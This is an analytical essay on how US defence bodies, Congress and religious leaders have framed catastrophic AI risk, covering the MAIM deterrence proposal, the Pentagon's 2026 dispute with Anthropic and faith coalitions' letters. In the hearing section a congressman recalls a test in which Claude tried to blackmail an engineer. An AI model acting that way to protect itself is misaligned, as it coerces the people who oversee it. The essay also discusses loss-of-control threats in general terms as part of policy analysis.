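They applied this scheme to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press, and counted how often certain themes appeared. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, regulation accounted for about 20% of the coded passages and militarisation for less than 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for about 3% and militarisation for nearly 11%. Scientists mostly wrote about humanity. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, counts as threat-based macrosecuritisation. A 2024 speech by the US secretary of state contained neither kind of security language.

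Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the kind of institution largely determines the kind of securitisation. That is plausible, but they studied only 25 texts, and a commission on national security would write about the armed forces in any case. They also found that the threat-based texts came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, so party could explain part of the pattern. They could not determine whether institution or party mattered more.

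### What defence bodies have worried about

Defence bodies have had four main worries about AI: that their country will fall behind a rival, that their own weapons will be unreliable, that enemies will misuse it, and that people will lose control of it.

In a January 2017 report on AGI, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the Pentagon, dismissed the idea that AI posed an existential threat. The scientists wrote that such talk came from one small area of AI research and that most computer scientists thought it uninformed at best. They were more concerned about reliability. Neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following written rules, could perform very well in tests, but no one could guarantee what they would do in a new situation.

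The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. Its members worried most that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade, and they wanted federal spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion. They opposed a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

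The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, aims to make it less likely that a weapon attacks something its operators did not mean to hit. It requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some new weapons. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

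The rules on nuclear weapons come closer to addressing the fear of losing control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The two rivals rarely accept the same limit, but neither had said it wanted to automate the decision, so they may have given up nothing. Both men were worried about a machine making a mistake, such as reading a flock of birds as a missile attack, whereas a misaligned system might understand the situation correctly and act against its owners.

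America's allies wrote similar rules. The British government promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, including "governability", which commits them to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This principle addresses unintended behaviour, the basic symptom of loss of control, but it depends on the off switch working.

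Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 addressed all four worries. He told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster so that the country would keep its lead. He also told the government's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models. These would assess whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and how far they could act without people. The tests of autonomy brought loss of control into a president's national security instructions, as one of several things to test.

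Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe its job as setting the Pentagon's policy on how to evaluate, govern and reduce the risks of advanced AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members, who are senior officials, must also forecast how AI will develop and track adversaries' progress. According to Lawfare, the act does not define AGI. A Senate bill of July 2025 had proposed a Pentagon committee with "Artificial General Intelligence" in its name, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records. If that bill was the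 forerunner, Congress removed the term from the committee's name before passing the act.

On paper, this committee is a standing body with AGI in its remit, eight years after the Pentagon's own scientific advisers dismissed the subject. But its two tasks, reducing risk and keeping up with rivals, can conflict. If members learn that a rival is close to AGI, the first task is a reason for caution and the second a reason for haste, and Congress did not say which takes priority.

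In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (the administration's current title for the secretary of defence), issued an AI strategy for his department. Its subsection on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put the right to "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, because he worried that suppliers' conditions might leave American forces without tools they needed.

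### Two races

In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing entitled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was against China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it by guarding its technology and cutting the bureaucracy that kept AI from soldiers and intelligence officers. The second was towards superintelligence, a race of "humanity against time" that he thought nobody could win. He compared it to the Cuban missile crisis and recommended narrow talks with Beijing, and possibly a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

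In the Copenhagen School's terms, Beall asked the same audience to protect the United States in the first race and humanity in the second.

Members of both parties took the second race seriously. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, who said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe" and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent actor the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues, and said that anybody who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer,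 and said he was not sure he felt a lot better after Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, tried to reassure him that safety testing could help.

The hearing was still mostly about China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI blogger thezvi reviewed the video member by member and found that most of the discussion concerned the contest between democracy and authoritarianism and the need to win it. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. When asked what mistakes Congress might make, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken named weak export controls and overregulation.

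Even some members who worried about superintelligence framed it as a Chinese problem. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked which red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that it was AI that does its own AI research, which would be just as hard to control in a laboratory in California. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions and said its purpose was to limit what America's adversaries might do. Tokuda was unusual in applying the danger to her own country, but her time ran out before anyone could answer.

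A hearing consists of remarks by individual politicians, which are the lowest level of uptake. These remarks still matter somewhat, because the members had joined the committee to deal with China and had little to gain from talking about machines escaping human control.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Three months before the hearing, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had tried in *Superintelligence Strategy* to make loss of control matter even to officials who think only about rivals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the national security commission, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine under which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

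One argument starts with a state that is racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate the others. If it loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain military capabilities that leave every other country at its mercy, such as the ability to find their hidden nuclear missiles. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it in either case, even if they disagree about which is more likely. A general who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction will still want to prevent the second outcome.

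Hendrycks and colleagues next argue that rivals can stop the project. Spies could degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model), hackers could attack the data centre, and as a last resort missiles could destroy it. They think sabotage is fairly easy compared with protecting such a project, so a government that understands the situation will not attempt one. They believe the great powers are already close to this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what goes on inside.

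*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under nonproliferation, states would keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists. Competitiveness would involve each country building its own chips and bringing AI into its armed forces. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, wanted policymakers to adopt all three parts and described the proposal as "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

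*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for deterrence without needing to convince officials that AI might turn on its makers. But deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has crossed the line. A missile launch is sudden and visible, whereas a company can approach superintelligence over several years through improvements that all look commercial. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the problems that have no clean technical answer. The third part of their strategy makes crossings even harder to identify, because a country that is building chips and arming itself with AI, as they recommend, looks from outside much like one making a bid for dominance.

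*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which broadly favours deterrence, identifies other weaknesses in it. Sabotage would slow AI down but not stop it permanently. It could also lead to war, and better cybersecurity would raise that risk, because if both sides made their projects hard to hack, they could threaten them only with missiles. Deterrence also offers little protection against an accident in a project that nobody thought worth attacking, such as a laboratory losing control of a system that its government had never meant to use for dominance.

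### Is security the best way into government?

Supporters of the security frame can build a four-premise argument from the work of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, though both researchers prefer ordinary regulation in the long run.

1. Governments act sooner on a danger when they already have people and money to deal with it, and security agencies have plenty of both. It is easier to get one state moving than to start with a treaty.
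2. Several of the worst AI risks threaten each state individually. No government wants terrorists to have help with a pathogen, and every government wants to keep its monopoly on force.
3. Measures that a state takes for its own sake often protect everyone. If Washington makes labs guard their models against Chinese spies, terrorists will find them harder to steal too.
4. National measures can lead to international ones. States gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of their own and then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

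If all four are right, people who worry about extinction from AI should raise it with the security services first and appeal to the interests of humanity later.

The first premise is the strongest because it matches what political scientists know about how governments allocate attention. The second is convincing about misuse, but for loss of control it requires officials to believe that their own side's AI could be the threat, which only a few members at the June hearing seemed to do. The third holds for measures such as guarding a model, which helps everyone, but not for a crash programme to build a bigger one. On the fourth, biological weapons were an easy case because the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on, whereas few generals expect AI to be as dispensable.

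Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, observe that people rally round states more durably than round humanity, partly because a state has a clear opponent. Critics of the security frame argue from this that security officials who take up AI will look for an opponent, find a rival power, and come to see the danger as that rival developing advanced AI first. The critics expect a government that believes this to militarise the technology, spend more on the race, take less care and distrust any agreement that might slow it down. In the worst case, it might bomb the rival's data centres. In his doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined earlier attempts to make states treat threats to humanity as security matters and concluded that they failed mainly because of rivalry between great powers.

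Supporters and critics of security agencies' involvement in AI agree that the agencies are powerful and that some of what they do would help. They disagree about whether officials will fear the technology or a rival country more once they control AI. If officials fear the technology more, their national measures will tend to protect other countries too, but if they fear the rival more, they will probably treat precautions as delays. The 2024 proposal to Congress for an AI Manhattan Project is evidence for the critics' view, because the commission behind it had studied the technology's power closely and recommended building it faster.

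### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the American defence establishment had to decide whether to accept limits on AI that Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes Claude, justified on safety grounds. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, the company had a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

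In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

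Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and said the company's selfishness was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth announced the designation just over an hour later and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws.

This closely follows the Copenhagen School's description. Two men with authority declared a threat to the country's troops and took measures far outside normal procurement, where an unhappy customer lets a contract end. Civilian agencies accepted it, and within days several of them, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cut off Claude.

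Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the written case for the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic changed it, and that the department would depend on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also complained that Anthropic had grown hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. AI safety researchers use much of the same vocabulary, and they also say that nobody can see inside these models well enough to vouch for them. They consider this a reason to limit what the models do, while Michael used it to justify getting rid of a supplier that wanted such limits.

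On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a deployed model. The department still claimed that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She thought that officials' conduct made their fear hard to believe. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential days before he called it a threat, and Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March that a contract was "very close".

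The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the second designation, made under a 2018 procurement law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. On the point about deployed models, he replied that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the military cannot keep using old ones for ever. He also saw no retaliation, since in his view the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its opinions about regulation.

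The judges' remarks at the hearing in May were consistent with this. Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability alone made a product a security risk, the Pentagon could not buy AI from anyone. The majority's reasoning depends on the narrower claim that a supplier that has refused some lawful uses might train that refusal into its next model.

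*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of vital equipment makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. This argument has some force, since an officer planning an attack needs to know that the software will work. But the Pentagon could have removed the uncertainty by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress never meant the law to cover a contractor's open and honest restrictions. She also pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

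The rulings concern different laws, so they do not formally contradict each other, and the Washington ruling leaves the 2018 designation in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

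The dispute is mostly bad news for people who hope to bring catastrophic risk into government through the security services. Agencies moved within hours, which confirms their first premise. But the third premise, that a state's selfish measures protect everyone, failed here because the department used its powers against a restriction on autonomous weapons. The courts gave Anthropic only partial protection. Judge Lin granted it a preliminary injunction in March, less than three weeks after it sued, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict".

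The case only partly fits the critics' prediction that security officials will sacrifice caution to beat a rival. When Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, they objected that a private company wanted to tell the armed forces what to do, and neither mentioned China. A defence ministry could have the same objection even if it were not racing a rival, and that objection would be an obstacle to any safety rule that comes from outside the chain of command.

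The dispute also gives little evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to signs of a system escaping control, because neither side was arguing about extinction. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because its model might make mistakes, the same worry about unreliable weapons that JASON had in 2017, and surveillance threatens liberty more than life. The two sides kept working together against misuse by enemies. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Amodei discussed with the White House how the government might use Anthropic's new model Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to deploy it.

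Former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers disagreed with Hegseth and filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former national security officials.

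## Religious bodies

Churches can affect AI policy only by persuading other people, since they do not buy weapons or license technology. Religious leaders have warned about AI, religious organisations have tried to change particular laws, and religious voters may have influenced politicians. Anyone can read the warnings that leaders signed, and lobbying leaves a record of letters and meetings, but the influence of religious voters is mostly conjecture so far.

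### What Christian leaders wrote

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, chose his name partly because Leo XIII had led the Catholic Church during the Industrial Revolution. On 15 May 2026 he signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, and published it ten days later. The encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), is about how to safeguard the human person in the age of AI. According to a commentary with the same title, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo puts human dignity at the centre and wants the Church to guide technology with ethics and justice. The day after signing the encyclical, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions. The Holy See sends ambassadors and signs treaties much as a state does, so the commission could count as a standing body on the scale of uptake, though it covers AI in general rather than catastrophic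 risk.

Readers in Washington connected the encyclical mainly with children and work. In *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026), Catholic policy experts said it was shaping conversations about AI and could help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. The American bishops had raised similar topics in a letter to Congress a year earlier. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* lists the letter's topics as family life, labour, healthcare, education, civic life, warfare, energy and the environment.

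Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome who also advises a Catholic chatbot, told Chow for *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (2025) that the Church values labour for the "interior growth and community ties" that come with it as well as for what it produces. On this view, paying an income to workers displaced by AI would not make up for their loss. Baggot is also concerned about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers. He has advised Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide in 2024 after he became romantically obsessed with one.

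Pope Leo said in September 2026 that concerns about AI going rogue were not "fake news" and that people should take them seriously, according to *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (ABC News, 2026). President Trump had said earlier that month that he had no concerns about extinction.

American evangelicals, the conservative Protestants who are among Trump's firmest supporters, had raised the subject with him sixteen months before, in a letter sent on 21 May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a secular non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has the letter on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). News reports differed on how many people had signed. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* mentioned two signers, the Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump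 to launch advisory council* about a dozen, and Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill* 18. The letter eventually carried 32 names, and its form for new signers probably explains most of the difference.

Only a few of the 32 lead national organisations. Johnnie Moore heads the Congress of Christian Leaders and served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. Samuel Rodriguez leads a large network of Hispanic churches, and Doug Clay is general superintendent of the Assemblies of God. Others include a retired English vicar, a French writer on digital ethics and a man who gave his position as "Christian and father".

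About a third of the letter concerns catastrophe or misuse. The signers wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They cited researchers' warnings of massive human suffering and asked the government to keep "nefarious actors" from using AI for harm. They mentioned mass unemployment and said that religious traditions warn against a world without work, but did not mention children. They also told Trump that America must win the AI race and that there was no alternative, but did not say what he should do if winning meant building the machines they opposed. Their one specific request was for an advisory council that included people of faith.

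In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on AI at a summit in Rome. The American Security Foundation organised both, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2025), a conservative think tank whose president signed the statement. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the statement at length on unreliable and biased systems, privacy, human relationships, the protection of children and the danger of worshipping a machine. The signers also wanted humanity to agree on a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". This is stricter than anything in the May letter, which Johnnie Moore also signed.

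A month later, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, summarises the dangers they saw in freezing state laws as risks to the dignity of work, human intellect, consent and the social compact. They wanted Congress to protect children from predatory online services, people from fake pornographic images of themselves, and workers from decisions by opaque software, and to leave states free to try out their own laws. They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and they said explicitly that they were not asking for a halt to progress.

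Some people signed both the Rome statement and the November letter, including Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. The Rome statement, which addressed the world in general, mentioned superintelligence. The November letter sought votes on a live proposal, and it mentioned children and workers instead. This may only be good lobbying, since a senator can more easily defend a vote to protect children than a vote against a technology that does not exist yet. Even so, catastrophic risk was largely absent from the religious text most closely aimed at legislation.

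### Disarmament at Castel Gandolfo

The Church's most direct involvement with catastrophic risk came in July 2026, when it hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. It met for three days at Borgo Laudato Si', an estate in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates, 30 former heads of state and government, and 20 AI experts, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The assembly adopted a declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). According to The Elders' page on the declaration (2026), its signers include former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege.

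The laureates took their main image from Leo, who has called for an "unarmed and disarming peace". They wrote that the world had missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons and was now starting "an equally dangerous AI race". They wanted to "disarm the next arms race" before it defined another century. Disarmament suggests a different remedy from the usual language of AI safety. A safety regulator makes a company test its product, whereas disarmament requires each rival to give up an advantage on condition that it can check the others. Calling for disarmament also means rejecting the view, which the evangelicals had accepted a year earlier, that the answer to a race is to win it.

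The laureates asked governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" by setting up shared mechanisms such as verification, which would prepare for a slowdown without yet starting one. They said nobody should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without people, unless there are means to monitor and halt it. That wording would let a company go ahead if it trusted its own means of halting the process. They were firmer on nuclear weapons, saying that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch and that a treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. They mentioned job loss once, as one of the things that would sharpen competition between nuclear powers.

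This declaration devotes most of its text to catastrophe, a far larger share than any of the American letters, and is also less religious than any of them. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) names Pugwash, a secular movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, as an organising partner. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* notes that another assembly of laureates had met in Chicago a year earlier. The declaration ends with an appeal by Albert Einstein and by Bertrand Russell, a critic of Christianity. But the Church provided the garden for the gathering, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the gathering explicitly grew out of the encyclical. It also calls the gathering the first time so large and varied a group had addressed the two arms races together. The former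 presidents and prime ministers in the group could not commit any government to action.

### Other faiths

Leaders of many other religions have signed statements about AI, but mostly about its fairness. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life and the Italian government drew up the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and other companies before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability and privacy, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023 at a Vatican event that the Rome Call (2023) organisation describes as a joint appeal for ethics in the design of AI. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders joined them in Hiroshima in July 2024, the Holy See Press Office (2024) reported. These leaders agreed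 to principles such as impartiality and privacy, but we can't infer from their signatures whether their communities fear losing control of AI.

Several Jewish leaders, including Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin, signed the Rome statement, which includes a red line on superintelligence. Rabbis also made up close to half the signers of the November letter to Congress, which had no such line.

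A prominent concern of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is how AI portrays religion. Gerrit Gong, one of the church's twelve apostles, told the Rome summit that societies benefit when people of faith are portrayed without bias, according to the church-owned Deseret News (2025). The church has led work on a tool that grades how AI models answer questions about religion. Latter-day Saints in Utah are organising a conference on AI and human flourishing and plan a multifaith council.

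Muslim groups have several AI projects under way, but it is too early to speak of a Muslim position on catastrophic risk. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa are working towards a declaration of Islamic principles for AI, and a group in Pakistan wants to combine traditional Islamic learning with technical knowledge. A scheme to teach religious leaders about AI's risks began with mosques around San Francisco and Seattle and evangelical churches in southern California, according to *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a secular think tank.

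### Is it a movement of its own?

A sceptic could argue, with a good deal of evidence, that secular campaigners found religious people to repeat their message. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute gave the May 2025 letter to journalists, according to Perrigo, and the institute still hosts it. The institute also supports the scheme in mosques and churches, as IST (2025) announced, and the Latter-day Saint conference in Utah, which is listed in its *2025 Grants*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a secular group that works on AI safety, publicised the November letter, and its vice president for communications told Chow that religious leaders speaking out had helped its mission. A man working on the tool for grading AI models told Deseret News (2025) that atheists help fund the foundation that sponsored the Rome summit, because they do not want AI to be anti-religious either.

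The largest scheme is the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The institute has funded sixteen projects, including work by The Gospel Coalition (a leading evangelical website), Orthodox scholars from several national churches, and a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, as well as a Reform Jewish programme for rabbis and a Hindu project in India. Applicants had to name "red lines" that AI must not cross, and the institute offered the evangelicals' sentence about uncontrollable machines as an example. It also referred applicants to its own position on AI so they could judge whether they agreed.

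Religious people were worrying about AI before this money arrived, so sharing a sponsor does not show that their concern came from it. Evangelicals published a statement of principles in 2019, and Russell Moore, then the Southern Baptists' spokesman on public ethics, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI (Christianity Today, 2019). A funder that wants allies will naturally look for people who already agree with it. The institute let each group choose its own red lines and barred grantees from spending the money on lobbying. Religious institutions also give out their own grants. The University of Notre Dame, which is Catholic, has funded a video course for pastors, according to its Institute for Ethics and the Common Good. And if sponsorship determined whose views a project expresses, the Rome Call would express those of Microsoft and IBM.

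The grantees' choice of projects supports this reply. The institute's main fear is that advanced AI will escape human control, but most of the sixteen project summaries are about dignity, the family, pastoral training or religious teaching. One refers to mitigating "the risks of advanced AI". Another covers effects ranging "from child safety to existential questions", where "existential" could refer to human extinction or the meaning of life.

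The reply is much stronger for worries about work, idolatry and the human person than for the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence. Those worries clearly come from the churches' own teaching, and would probably survive if every secular grant ended. The fear of superintelligence is missing from the principles of the Rome Call but prominent in 2025 texts that had help from secular organisations. Experts were also petitioning the Pope directly. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Leo and "all People of Good Will" from a roundtable of technologists and scholars of various faiths, warned of the vast sums going into technology that could surpass human intelligence. Religious leaders probably learned about loss of control from such people, just as ministers did. They can still be sincere, as bishops can be about climate change, which most of them also learned about from others.

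The sponsors could still make the movement look bigger than it is, because one organised group issued two letters under different names. The June 2025 letter to Congress against a moratorium on state AI laws came from a working group, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025). The November letter came from the Word & Wisdom Coalition, nearly the same name in English, and much of the letter's opening matches June's word for word.

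### A false god

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, spoke about superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. Most of the roughly 1,200 attendees would have called themselves Christian. He later posted the text for AI safety researchers as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He explained there that he wanted to build a coalition with conservatives, whom he thought AI safety advocates had neglected, and to find out which arguments worked on them.

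Miller told the audience that superintelligence was "a false god" that would ruin people's chances of survival, along with education, work, marriage and religion. He started with extinction, which he thought was well over 50% likely. But many people seemed to him "weirdly unconcerned" about it, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, husbands would stop being breadwinners, and young people would prefer artificial lovers to marriage. He said the builders of AI had replaced religion with faith in a "sand-god", so called because silicon comes from sand. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate. He wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to stigmatise everyone involved in it as evil.

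The extinction argument in Miller's talk is the standard secular one, and the religious language is mostly there for the audience. But Miller, a secular speaker, borrowed the charge of idolatry from the Church. In January 2025 the Vatican had warned in a long document on AI that "substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry", as Perrigo reported.

The coalition mixes extinction and idolatry arguments, and its members can work together as long as nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. They would probably split if someone found out how. If engineers proved that a superintelligence would stay under control, the extinction argument would lose most of its force, but the idolatry argument would be unaffected, because an obedient superintelligence would still be a false god. The signers of the Rome statement left room for a superintelligence that was safe and that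 the public wanted, but Miller did not.

Winning over one audience with language that insults another also causes problems. Kaj Sotala, a commenter who liked the idea of reaching conservatives, objected that Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community along with the industry, including the "rationalists" who had done a lot of the early work on the problem. Listeners who believed Miller would have reason to distrust the people who knew the subject best. Miller replied that technical safety work had no chance of slowing AI down and that moral stigma was the main power his side had. His reply makes sense if a shutdown is the only goal, but a government that wants to test models or write standards needs those experts.

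Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, spoke at the same conference about transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to transcend the human condition (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). He said that AI threatened the common man and that the American republic rests on the common man's worth. His argument did not rely on the risk of human extinction.

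### Voters and laws

The argument that religious voters are moving politicians starts with their numbers. White evangelicals are about a quarter of American voters, Chow notes, and most support a president whose AI policy some of their leaders now oppose. Brad Littlejohn, who co-leads Faith Family Technology, a network of religious people and policy writers, told Chow that more and more conservative Christians were realising they disagreed with the administration's approach. Littlejohn is well placed to hear of such a change, though he is also trying to bring it about.

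Polls of believers would be better evidence than organisers' impressions. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology and found many of them worried by the rush to build AI, but clergy may not share their congregations' priorities. A Gallup survey that Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, quoted to her colleagues found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, including 79% of Republicans and independents. With support that broad, a Republican who backs such rules may be responding to religious voters or to voters in general. The survey also measured people's opinions but not how much the issue mattered to them, so it cannot show whether churchgoers vote on it.

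The record of organised lobbying is better. Members of Littlejohn's network wrote and circulated letters against preemption, and talked privately with the team behind *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, which was campaigning against the moratorium from the right. The National Association of Evangelicals joined the June 2025 letter, arguing that federal and state governments both had a part in protecting people from abuse. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Matsui's list of opponents also includes 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. Religious groups probably made it easier for some Republicans to vote against their president's advisers, but a vote that lopsided would have gone the same way without them.

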